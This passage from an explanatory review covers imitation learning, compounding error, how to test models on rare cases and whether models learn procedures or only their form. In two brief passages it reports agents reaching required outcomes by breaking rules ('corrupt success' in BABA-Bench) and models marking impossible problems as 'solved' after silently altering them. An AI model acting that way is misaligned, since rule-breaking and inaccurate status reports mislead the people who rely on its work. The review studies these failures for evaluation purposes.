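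The encouraging result also requires a model that can represent the expert's policy. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studied imitators that could not. The experts were programs controlling a simulated walker, dog or humanoid, with full information about the state of the body. The imitators saw only the last three observations. As the researchers lengthened the task from 50 steps to 450, the shortfall of behaviour cloning grew strongly, even after they adjusted for length and for errors in predicting the expert's actions. Foster and colleagues had seen little such growth in similar tasks where the imitator could represent the expert's policy.

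Song and colleagues conclude that this kind of mismatch, known as *misspecification*, may be a more fundamental cause of compounding error than a shortage of data. They compared two separate sets of experiments, so other differences between the sets could have contributed to the result. Their conclusion does fit the bail court, where more examples from the best judges would not help a model that has no information about defendants' mental health. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) adds that in the worst case, efficient methods probably cannot do much better than next-word prediction, which can multiply the error from misspecification by a factor proportional to *H*.

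The choice of expert can reduce the mismatch. In some of Song and colleagues' tests, random disturbances affected the body's movements. Experts trained with stronger disturbances than those in the test sometimes produced better imitators than experts trained for exactly the test conditions, probably because their actions varied less between states that the imitator could not tell apart. The improvement was large for the humanoid and modest for the dog.

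Simchowitz and colleagues proved that imitation can fail badly when actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does, even if the effects of a disturbance die out quickly by themselves and the expert's actions vary smoothly with the state. Under these conditions, the error of a smooth imitator without randomness can exceed its error on the expert's own data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, *H*.

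The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations do not distinguish. Each has an expert whose actions keep it stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but a poor imitation of either expert. An imitator that copies closely enough to score well will destabilise one of the two systems, where its small errors then compound. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing or acting at random led to larger errors than the learned policies at first, but smaller errors than any of them in the end.

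The same paper describes ways to limit the exponential growth in error. An imitator can commit to several actions at a time, or use a *diffusion policy*, which generates varied actions by gradually refining random noise. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states around the expert's usual path also help, even with plain behaviour cloning. For discrete choices, such as the next word or whether to include a study, the growth is at most polynomial, so the exponential result should not be a concern when training a model to review papers.

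### What decomposition gains

Breaking a procedure into steps can reduce how much a model has to learn. If a procedure has ten steps and each can be done in ten ways, such as ten ways of searching and ten ways of screening, the complete procedure has ten billion possible forms. No set of demonstrations could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. But if the steps are independent, meaning that the right way to do one does not depend on how the others are done, the model has only 10 × 10 = 100 step variants to learn. Each demonstration shows ten of these, so if all variants are equally common, 100 demonstrations have about a 99.7% chance of including every one.

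Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, proved a theorem along these lines. For tasks with *T* steps and *D* possible variants of each, a suitable learner needs only about

$$D \ln(100\,D\,T)$$

randomly chosen training tasks to work out every step of a new task, with at most a 2% chance of failure. For ten steps and ten variants, that is 93 tasks out of ten billion. The learner gets unlimited examples of each training task and some worked examples of the new one, and the variants must differ enough for it to tell them apart. The theorem also makes every variant equally likely, which rules out rare ones. A variant that comes up once in a thousand demonstrations still has a 13.5% chance of being absent from 2,000 of them, however well somebody has divided the task.

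Abedsoltan and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each task used strings of ones and zeros with a few secret positions, and the answer was whether those positions contained an odd number of ones. The model had to infer the positions from worked examples. When the examples gave only the final answer, the models did little better than chance on new sets of positions, however many tasks they had trained on. But when the examples also gave the running answer after each secret position, training on 122 tasks with seven secret positions in strings of 15 was enough for over 95% accuracy on more than 6,000 others.

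In two further tests, the strings had ten positions, three of them secret, and the researchers left out certain tasks on purpose:

| Tasks left out of training | Accuracy on those tasks |
|---|---|
| Positions 4 and 6 both secret | 96.2% |
| Position 5 as the second secret position | 45.6% |

The models handled the new combination easily. On the unseen step they did no better than guessing, although they had learned in training to use position 5 as the first and the third secret position. These were small networks trained only on the puzzle, and a large model with broad training might well transfer the step. Still, practice with blood tests in one part of medicine may not be enough for a model to use them in another.

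Real steps are seldom fully independent either. If the right variant of one step depends on the variant of another, the model has to learn 100 pairs for those two steps and 80 variants for the other eight. That makes 180 items instead of 100. If three steps depend on one another, the total is 1,070. Much of expert judgement is noticing such connections. For example, if an expert learns while clarifying the question that the person asking has haemochromatosis, that changes which study participants should count as "similar to me" when the expert screens the studies.

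The calculation doesn't help with a case that needs a different plan. All ten billion combinations are versions of the same ten steps in the same order, so if those steps are about searching the literature, none of the combinations starts with a blood test.

### What decomposition costs

Every additional step is another opportunity to fail. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time, mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all 50 succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length *L* at which a model with accuracy *q* per step completes a task with probability *r*:

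$$L \approx \frac{\ln r}{\ln q}$$

A model that is 99% accurate on each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, the number rises to about 693, so a small gain in reliability on each step can make much longer procedures practical.

The error rate of the models Sinha and colleagues tested was not constant, however. The researchers gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word at a time, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first addition almost perfectly. Yet when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 additions without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per addition, its chance would have been 86%.

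Part of the reason was that earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models, including larger ones, became less accurate on later turns. This is much like the compounding error that Ross and Bagnell described, with the error-filled record as the unfamiliar state. Models trained to write a reasoning trace before answering largely avoided the effect. The best of these at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

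Another way to stop old mistakes from affecting new steps is to run each step separately, with no record of the earlier ones. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried this in *LEAD* on two puzzles, with the winning strategy written out in the prompt. Isolating the steps generally helped, but it also prevented later steps from undoing earlier mistakes. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, errors were rare at every step, and a majority vote over several attempts at each step removes most such errors.

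In the other puzzle, Checkers Jumping, two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but once there were 12 pieces on each side, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. It tended to make the same mistake on each attempt, so voting selected that mistake. An average error rate doesn't show whether errors are concentrated in a few steps. With 12 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 168 steps. If one step fails half the time and the others never fail, the average error rate is the same as if every step failed about 0.3% of the time, but voting can fix the errors only in the second case.

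To remedy this, Pushkin and Abbé had the model work out eight moves at once whenever its separate attempts at the next move disagreed, so that the consequences of a bad move could be seen. With 12 pieces a side, o4-mini never solved the puzzle using isolated steps alone. Voting raised its success rate to 16%, and looking ahead raised it to 56%. Different models also had trouble with largely different moves, so a second model might catch some of the first one's errors. But a model looks ahead only when its own attempts disagree, so it wouldn't do so if it gave the woman with haemochromatosis the same wrong advice every time.

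## How failure in rare cases is measured

Suppose a model is right in 99% of common cases and in 40% of cases of a kind that comes up once in a thousand. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.999 \times 0.99 + 0.001 \times 0.40 = 0.9894$$

or 98.9%. If the model got every one of the rare cases wrong, the figure would still round to 98.9%, and if it handled them as well as the common ones, it would be 99.0%. Nobody could tell from the average which of these models is safe to use on an unusual patient.

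*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes the same problem in models that read scans. *Hidden stratification* means that the data contain unrecognised subsets of cases. Accuracy on clinically important subsets can differ by up to 20%. Researchers can look for such subsets by labelling likely ones in advance, reading a model's errors, or having an algorithm group similar cases.

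### Test designs

The simplest remedy is to report accuracy separately for common and rare cases. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, recommend this but point out that the field has no stable definition of "rare". *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) counts a disease as rare if it is in the least frequent quarter of diseases seen in training. Under this rule, the cut-off was 3 mentions for one test set and 30 for another.

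The measured drop in accuracy also depends on how results are averaged. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, sorted patient records by how common each patient's disease is. When every patient counted equally, the accuracy of small models fell from around 40% to 5% or less on the rarest diseases. When every disease counted equally, accuracy fell only by a factor of two to six. Both results show where the models fail but not why, since rare diseases may simply be harder to diagnose.

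Researchers get closer to the cause of a failure by *holding out* a whole kind of case, removing it from training and testing on it afterwards. They train a second model with those cases left in to see how hard they are for a model that has seen some. The removal has to be thorough. Zhao and colleagues found that about 15 examples of an unfamiliar operation in every 100,000 were generally enough for a model to pick it up quickly.

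Holding out random questions from a benchmark is a much weaker test of failure in rare cases, because the model has still trained on questions of the same kind. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model on half of a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on the other half as well, but stayed flat, close to chance, on a related benchmark.

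#### Changing one decisive fact

A tester can also take a familiar case and change one fact that reverses the right answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) calls a group of such edited cases a *contrast set*. For the iron procedure, the tester would describe the same tired 45-year-old woman twice and mention haemochromatosis in only one of the descriptions. A model that recommends iron both times has ignored the haemochromatosis or misjudged it. The model should get credit only if it answers both cases correctly, because a model that advised everyone against iron would always be right about the woman with haemochromatosis.

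Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, used 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one version was solvable and the other was physically impossible because of a single changed value or assumption. They counted false alarms on the solvable versions, and in one analysis compared models only on pairs whose solvable version both models had solved. Three recent models missed 12 impossible problems in total. In 11 of those replies, the model stated the flaw and solved a corrected problem, but still reported the original as "solved". A program that read only the reported status would have recorded those 11 replies as failures to notice the flaw.

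If a model fails on the changed case, it may have memorised the familiar one, or it may be unable to reason about the change. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a reworded control to separate these explanations. A well-known puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both take the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. With 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons they obviously can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

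Malek and colleagues made many famous puzzles trivial in this way, then retold the trivial versions in a new setting, such as football fans changing teams. Every model did better on the retold versions. OpenAI's o1, for example, solved 77% of the original puzzles, 50% of the trivial versions and 59% of the retold ones, so memorised wording explains only part of its failure on the trivial puzzles. Another sign of memorisation is a wrong answer that would have been right for the original problem, which *ReverseMath* (2026) calls "answer anchoring".

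Pairs like these show whether a model uses a fact somebody gives it, but not whether it would look for one on its own. To test a model on the woman who doesn't know she has haemochromatosis, the tester has to let it ask questions or order a blood test, and record whether it does.

#### Changing length, format or combination

Some tests keep the skill the same and change the cases it is applied to. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a test in which a model built search trees more lopsided than those it had trained on. It outperformed the untrained model throughout. A fall in accuracy on such a test would suggest that the model had learned surface features of its training cases rather than the skill.

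A fall in accuracy on longer tasks is harder to interpret, because small slips add up over many steps even when a model's judgement is intact. Only accuracy well below what the model's error rate per step predicts would suggest another cause. The test itself may also be faulty. Malek and colleagues cite criticism of Shojaee and colleagues' widely discussed puzzle test, which included some unsolvable puzzles and may not have accounted for limits on the length of a model's answer.

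Testers should decide what counts as a new combination of familiar steps before they see any results. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) sorted the work of coding agents into familiar procedures, novel actions and combinations of problems that the agent had solved separately, and found that the agents failed most often on the combinations. But the paper's definition of a combination includes the agent's failure on the combined problem, so the finding is at least partly circular.

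#### Scoring the steps apart from the result

A model can reach the right answer through wrong steps, or write correct steps and still give a wrong answer. In the letter puzzles of Zhao and colleagues, shifting APPLE through the alphabet and rotating it gives CCYRN in either order. Models trained on one order and tested on the other always wrote the steps in the wrong order but always got the right answer. Models trained on every pairing of these operations except a double rotation wrote correct steps for it every time, but their final answer was right only 0.01% of the time. Scoring only the final answers would have given the first group a perfect score and the second a score near zero.

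Agents can reach the right end state by breaking rules, which *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls "corrupt success". In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, 46.7% of runs reached every required outcome, but only 33.8% did so without breaking a rule. Research on automated driving also measures whether a model's reasoning agrees with its action.

Step scores can mislead in rare cases. Graders who compare a model's steps with the standard procedure will mark the model down for skipping the literature search when a patient has haemochromatosis, even though an expert would also skip it. Someone with expert judgement therefore has to write a separate list of acceptable steps for each unusual case.

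### How many cases a test needs

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of rare cases, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model handles n rare cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate in such cases is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the *rule of three* and apply it to side effects that no participant in a trial has had. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on at most 1% of rare cases, a tester therefore needs 300 of them without a failure. If rare cases come up once in a thousand, finding 300 takes a random sample of about 300,000 cases. An expert who spent ten minutes on each would need 50,000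 hours to go through them all.

A model that fails on 0.5% of rare cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing 300 of them without a failure. One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 470 cases to support the same claim. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone who sees a zero count should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. If graders catch only half of a model's failures, the upper bound doubles.

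A result of zero can also mean that the test included no rare cases. If a kind of case comes up once in a thousand, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls this an "empty-tail artifact" and gives an example from its own experiments on how models respond when a software tool occasionally breaks. At the three lowest failure rates, the random schedule produced no broken tools, so the models had no failures to respond to.

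Showing that a model is bad takes far fewer cases than showing that it is good. If a model gets 8 of 20 rare cases right, its true accuracy is probably between 22% and 61%, which is enough to rule out an accuracy near 99%. Running one case many times can't replace testing more cases, because repeated runs only measure how often the model's randomness causes an error on that case, not how it performs on other patients.

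### Choosing or generating rare cases

Because random sampling takes so many cases to find enough rare ones, testers usually search records for rare cases or write new ones. The resulting test set has an unrealistically high share of rare cases, but testers can easily correct for this if they know how often each kind occurs. With 300 common and 300 rare cases, the model from the start of this section would score 69.5%. Weighting its accuracy on common cases by 0.999 and on rare cases by 0.001 restores the 98.9%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes this kind of re-weighting for safety tests.

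Weights can't correct for kinds of case that nobody thought to include. People collect the exceptions they already recognise, which are also the ones most likely to appear in a written procedure. A case written for a test tends to state the decisive fact plainly, whereas a real patient may mention it in passing or not at all. Testers also favour cases that models get wrong. Yang and Wang chose their types of problem partly from the failures of one model, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, which puts that model at a disadvantage in any comparison.

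Engineers also use *subset simulation* to estimate the probability of rare failures. If failures occur in 1% of the cases of a type that comes up once in a thousand, their overall probability is one in 100,000. By the rule of thumb in *SCARCE* (2026), estimating that probability from random cases takes about ten million cases. Subset simulation instead approaches the failure in stages, and about a tenth of the cases at each stage reach the next. Five stages give a probability of one in 100,000, so at a thousand cases per stage, the estimate would need only about 5,000 cases. But the tester needs a measure of how close each case is to failure. For a bridge this could be the stress on a beam, but there is no obvious scale for how close a patient is to being an exception. *SCARCE* tries to learn such a measure from data, which seems less promising when a single fact changes the right answer.

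### When a failure counts as a loss

A model that does badly on rare cases has not necessarily lost anything, because the experts it learned from might do badly on them too. A tester therefore needs results from the same experts on the same cases. To find out whether the written steps are to blame, the tester also needs a model that started from the same point and trained on the same cases without the steps. Some invented figures show how the comparison works:

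| | Common cases | Rare cases |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 97% | 70% |
| Model trained on steps and answers | 97% | 50% |
| Model trained on answers only | 97% | 65% |

The model trained on steps is 47 points worse on rare cases than on common ones. The experts are 27 points worse, which reflects how hard the rare cases are. Of the remaining 20 points, 15 disappear when the developers train the model on answers only, so training on the steps appears to have caused that part of the drop. The last 5 points must have another cause, such as too few examples. If the model trained on answers only had also scored 50%, there would be no reason to attribute any of the drop to the steps.

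Random variation can easily hide such differences. With 30 separate rare cases per model, the standard error of that 15-point difference is about 13 points, and with 300 it is about 4. Results can also change from one day to the next. Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of Yang and Wang's 30 impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 in a new run about a day later with the same prompts, which nearly eliminated its large lead over an older version.

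#### Measuring the experts

Experts' results depend heavily on the conditions of the test. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 specialist radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the scans the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 added scans in a laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer, they missed 12%.

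The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but the result fits laboratory studies in which people overlook rare targets. A test set full of rare cases therefore overstates how well experts perform at work. A model that found 80% of these cancers would find fewer than the radiologists did in the laboratory, but more than the same department does in daily practice.

Many evaluations have no human results. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images and found that 52 gave no human baseline and only one stated a time limit. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that existing baselines are too weak and too poorly documented to support claims that a model outperforms people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing a representative sample of educated adults and giving them the same instructions, response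 format and tools as the model. That sample suits the paper's purpose but would be the wrong comparison for expert judgement.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of research skill, comes closer to what is needed. At least two experts attempt each task with the same time and computing budget as the AI system. But the baseline is the best of their attempts, which is a higher standard than a typical expert meets. If two experts are each right 70% of the time and err independently, at least one of them is right 91% of the time.

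### Whether a case is rare for the model

A case that is rare in an expert's work may be common in a model's training text, and vice versa. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) counted medical abbreviations in hospital notes and in public training data. "AVSS", which doctors write every day for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appeared 10,766 times in the notes but in only about 12 documents of one huge training collection. "GBM", for glioblastoma, a brain tumour that most doctors never see, appeared 1,824 times in the notes and in about 204,000 documents of the collection.

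Holding cases out of the expert demonstrations does not remove them from this earlier training. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and found equivalents of all the problems in one programming benchmark and at least 76% of those in another. The most effective standard filter would have removed only 6.5% of the duplicates. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models. *OODBench* (2026) infers that cases are unfamiliar to a closed model if its results on them resemble those of open models, but a model can also do badly on familiar cases that are hard.

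Researchers can avoid doubt about whether a model has already been trained on the test cases by training a small model from scratch, or by building the test from a known training collection, as *LongTail-Swap* (2025) does for rare words. With a closed model, they can still compare versions trained with and without the expert's steps, because both had the same earlier training. This comparison can show whether the steps had an effect, but not whether the cases were new to the model.

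### When experts disagree about the answer

Errors in the answer key limit how accurately a test can measure failure, and keys are least reliable for unusual cases. If the key is wrong for 5% of rare cases, a perfect model will appear to fail on 5% of them, and testing more cases cannot show that its failure rate is below 1%. Yang and Wang cite an audit that revised almost half of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions. For their own problems, they required two independent methods of calculation to agree to one part in a million.

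In medicine, later events sometimes show what the correct diagnosis was. Evans and colleagues used scans of cancers confirmed by biopsy, and healthy scans from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two more years. Where there is no such evidence, testers usually ask several experts and take the majority view. This is risky for rare cases, because colleagues who miss the exception may outvote the one specialist who recognises it.

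Using an automated grader does not remove the disagreement among experts. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a model that graded conversations agreed with the majority of human experts 83.3% of the time, and tended to agree less on measures where the experts agreed less with one another. A better approach is to let the experts explain their answers to each other before they settle on an answer key, and to report separately the cases that still divide them. On those cases, a tester can check whether the model being tested agrees with individual experts about as often as the experts agree with one another, but can't treat its disagreement with the majority as a loss of judgement.

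## Whether a model learns the procedure or only its form

A model trained on an expert's steps may learn to carry them out, or it may learn only what they usually look like. On familiar cases, both can give identical results. In medicine it is hard to tell which the model has learned, even on unfamiliar cases, because nobody knows exactly what steps the best expert would take. Researchers therefore use mazes, letter puzzles and simulated robots, where they know the right procedure and can change one thing at a time.

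### Copying a search through a maze

In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) used as the expert a computer program that finds its way through a maze by *breadth-first search*. The program marks every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. Then it traces the route back to the start and makes the first move.

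Behaviour cloning trains a network only on the expert's moves. For *procedure cloning*, the researchers also saved a picture of the marked cells after each round of the search, and trained a network to predict each picture from the one before. In a new maze, the network predicts one picture after another until the traced route reaches the agent's position, then makes the move marked there.

Procedure cloning solved every unseen maze, while behaviour cloning solved none of the larger ones, which measured 32 cells by 32. The networks had trained on 40 mazes at most. Behaviour cloning was nearly perfect on those, so it had enough capacity for the task but had learned nothing it could use in other mazes. The researchers trained another network to predict the same pictures, but only as an extra output alongside the move. This helped in mazes of 16 by 16 but not in the larger ones. Apparently,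 learning to predict the steps was not enough, and the network had to compute its move from them.

Procedure cloning also kept its advantage under bigger changes. The training mazes consisted of narrow tunnels, but it still did much better than behaviour cloning on test mazes with no inner walls or with walls in blocks. A model can sometimes cope with a change better than the procedure it imitates. In a set of small video games, the expert was a program that searched through possible futures. When the researchers made the controls unreliable, this search did badly, at least without extensive tuning, and the model that had imitated it did better.

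*When Intermediate Supervision Doesn’t Help* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Its networks were *recurrent*, meaning they applied the same calculation to the maze repeatedly. Networks trained on the steps of classical search strategies reproduced those strategies on test mazes, but they did worse on every generalisation test than networks trained end to end, using only finished solutions. The step-trained networks' performance collapsed on mazes whose corridors connected differently, whichever strategy they had learned.

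Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study compared the steps with. The behaviour-cloning network chose its move in a single pass, whereas procedure cloning ran its network once for every round of the search, so some of the benefit could have come from the repetition rather than the steps. In the later study, the networks without steps could also repeat their calculation. *Can You Learn an Algorithm* (2021) had already found that repetition helps a great deal. Recurrent networks trained on small mazes solved more of the large ones than ordinary networks did, and running them for longer increased the number further.

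Repetition can't be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues also took a network that repeats a built-in planning calculation up to 40 times and trained it on moves alone, and it generalised poorly. They point out that its designers had originally given it 5,000 training mazes with seven demonstrations each. Steps may therefore be most valuable when examples are scarce, because every round of the search is a training example. A network with plenty of mazes can find its own method, and teaching it someone else's steps may then only hinder it. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn’t Help* similarly suggests that having to produce readable steps may make a network less flexible.

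Breadth-first search is also unusually easy to copy. Each picture contains everything the network needs to produce the next one, whereas a doctor's notes rarely contain everything needed for the next step. The same simple rule, marking any open cell next to a marked one, applies everywhere in the maze.

### A procedure that fails on loops

A network can also learn a genuine procedure, but the wrong one. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) examined two networks that other researchers had trained on solutions alone. All the training mazes were 9 by 9, had no loops and started in a dead end.

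Both networks could solve much larger mazes if they ran for long enough, and one of them, DT-Net, solved every test maze up to 99 by 99. But when the researchers moved the start out of the dead end, accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for the other network. Running them for longer didn't help. Adding loops to the mazes also reduced accuracy sharply.

DT-Net's mistakes suggest that it had learned to solve mazes by filling in dead ends. This method crosses out every cell that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, and repeats until nothing changes. *understanding mesa optimization using toy models* attributes it to a similar network. In a maze without loops, only the route remains. But every cell on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so the method never crosses it out, and the loops stay attached to the route. DT-Net made the same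 error. On 143,000 mazes of various kinds, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including when both were wrong.

It was still only an approximation. Dead-end filling works perfectly well when the start has several exits, and DT-Net often failed on those mazes.

Dead-end filling and a full search give the same answer on every maze in the training set, so adding more such mazes could not have taught the network to use the full search instead. An expert's demonstrations on ordinary patients can likewise fail to distinguish the expert's full procedure from a shortcut that gives the same answers on those patients.

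More varied training helped only in part. When Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on mazes with even a few loops, overall accuracy improved greatly. But these networks were worse at mazes larger than those in training, and the researchers could no longer identify the method the networks used.

### Shifting and rotating letters

A language model writes its steps as text, which makes it easier to mistake the form of a procedure for the procedure itself. *Faith and Fate* (Nouha Dziri and colleagues, 2023) used tasks such as multiplying long numbers to argue that language models often match fragments of calculations from their training data, without learning to solve such problems systematically. The letter puzzles of Zhao and colleagues test this idea under tighter control, because the researchers chose all of their models' training data.

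In one experiment, the training problems all applied the alphabet shift twice, with the result of the first shift written out before the answer. Each shift moves a letter 13 places in the 26-letter alphabet, so the second shift restores the original string. The researchers then asked the model for a single shift of AABD, which is NNOQ. The model wrote NOAZNNOQ, followed by a marker for another shift, and then gave AABD as its answer. The last four letters of NOAZNNOQ are the correct answer, but the model continued as if the problem required two shifts.

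The models were just as rigid about string length. After training on four-letter strings, they were right every time on four letters and never on two, three, five or six. When one model received the five letters IGLLQ, it returned only four letters.

The training data may also explain why the models failed on double rotation. In the three pairs of operations they had trained on, whenever the first operation was a rotation, the second was a shift. The rule "after a rotation, do a shift" therefore fits every training example as well as "do what the instruction asks". Zhao and colleagues found that the models tended to copy the most similar pair they had seen.

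The models' correct answers on pairs in a new order didn't show understanding either, because those two operations give the same result in any order. The researchers then replaced the shift with a reversal of the string, which makes the order matter. Models trained on one order got both the steps and the answers wrong every time they were tested on the other.

The researchers support their account with a theorem. Apart from a term that shrinks as the training set grows, it states that

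$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta$$

where *R* is the average penalty for errors on the training or test cases and *B* is the largest possible penalty on a single case. Δ measures how much the two sets of cases differ, from 0 if they have the same mix to 1 if they have nothing in common.

The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it can't show that a model will fail. For entirely novel cases, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*, twice the maximum penalty, so the theorem allows anything from complete failure to perfect success. The argument that models learn only the form therefore depends on the experiments.

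#### How far small models speak for large ones

The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and all sizes failed in much the same way. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two general language models on the puzzles:

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of problem as in training | 100% | 100% |
| New pairing of known operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
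| One step, after training on two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps, after training on two | 0% | 0.26% |

Neither their size (8 and 14 billion parameters) nor their pretraining on enormous amounts of ordinary text protected these models. But the fine-tuning was extreme. It used about three million examples of one puzzle (24,000 rounds of 128), written in a notation that had no prior meaning for the models, with no explanation in words of what the operations do.

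A large model can behave quite differently when someone explains the task. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 followed a stated rule through very long running totals, though it had probably not been trained on totals of exactly that length. The letter puzzles are therefore weak evidence about what large models can do in general, or about fine-tuning on reasoning traces from many different tasks. They are better evidence about what happens when a developer fine-tunes a model heavily on one expert procedure that always has the same form. If every example has six steps, the model may write six steps for a patient who needs only one. Adding a few shorter and longer examples would probably help, since Zhao and colleagues' models needed only a few examples to learn an unfamiliar operation.

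### Recombining known steps

New combinations of steps should be the easiest kind of unusual case, because the model has practised every step. Small models handled them in the bit-string puzzles of Abedsoltan and colleagues, after training on more than a hundred tasks. In the letter puzzles they failed, after training on at most three pairs. Two studies from 2026 help explain the difference.

In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked with 24 operations on strings and 10 ways of passing results from one step to another. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a language model on worked solutions with two or three operations. It then solved 83% of three-step problems with combinations that had appeared in training, but only 22% of those with new ones.

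In another experiment, the worked solutions all had three steps and the test problems had four, in combinations the model had not seen. Some models also went through the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the right final string:

| Training | Accuracy on new four-step problems |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on three-step solutions | 4.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on single operations | 14.8% |
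| The same, then reinforcement learning on three-step problems | 42.6% |

Practising the operations in combination therefore helped much more than practising them one at a time. The researchers found the same when they left eight operations out of the reinforcement learning and then put them back. Practice on problems that combined a missing operation with others restored much of the lost accuracy, while practice on the operation alone did little for longer problems.

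Kong and colleagues argue that a step in worked solutions nearly always appears with the same other steps, so a model can reproduce the whole solution without learning where one step ends and the next begins. When the model makes its own attempts, it tries the steps in other arrangements and learns which work. The best of these models still failed on more than half of the new problems.

*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines which combinations a training set needs. A simulated robot had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. Every training set included each object, container and button at least once, and all sets had the same number of demonstrations. On tasks left out of the training set, the robot succeeded in 0.8% of attempts when the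 set covered 4 of the 64 tasks, 24% when it covered 8, and 82% when it covered 16.

The choice of tasks also mattered. One robot was trained on 16 tasks chosen so that every pair, such as a particular object with a particular button, occurred exactly once. It succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48 tasks. A robot trained on all 64 tasks succeeded in 78.6% of attempts overall.

In the sparsest set, each object always went with its own container and its own button, so any one of the three instructions was enough to identify the whole task. The robot succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts at other combinations. After it was shown one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, this rose to 54.7%. The combinations were no longer new by then, but a robot trained from scratch on the same total number of demonstrations did much worse. The first robot had therefore probably learned the movements already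 and lacked only the connection between instructions and movements.

In a further task, the correct first step depended on the second. The robot had to put two objects into different containers, but its instructions named a container only for the second object. A policy that received only the instruction for its current step lacked the information to place the first object correctly, however many demonstrations it had. A policy that received the full instructions put both objects in the same container much less often, at least when its training covered every relevant pair.

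Dividing a procedure into separate modules can produce wrong results even when each module does its own step well, because a module may need a fact that belongs to a different step.

### When the procedure has to find the missing fact

In the puzzles, the model had all the information it needed from the start, but the woman who does not know about her haemochromatosis needs a procedure that uncovers a missing fact. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot could find missing information in ten simulated kitchen tasks. The robot might have to search in the dark with a lamp, lift mugs to read the labels underneath, or weigh parcels to find the odd one out. It also had to decide when it had enough information to finish.

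The researchers fine-tuned π0.5, a general robot-control model, on 5,000 successful demonstrations. The scripts that generated these had access to all the hidden information but searched as if they did not, so that the demonstrations would include the search. The test used the same ten tasks in kitchens with unfamiliar styles and, in some cases, unfamiliar arrangements of the puzzle. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 1 of 50 attempts at one task and in none of the 450 attempts at the other nine.

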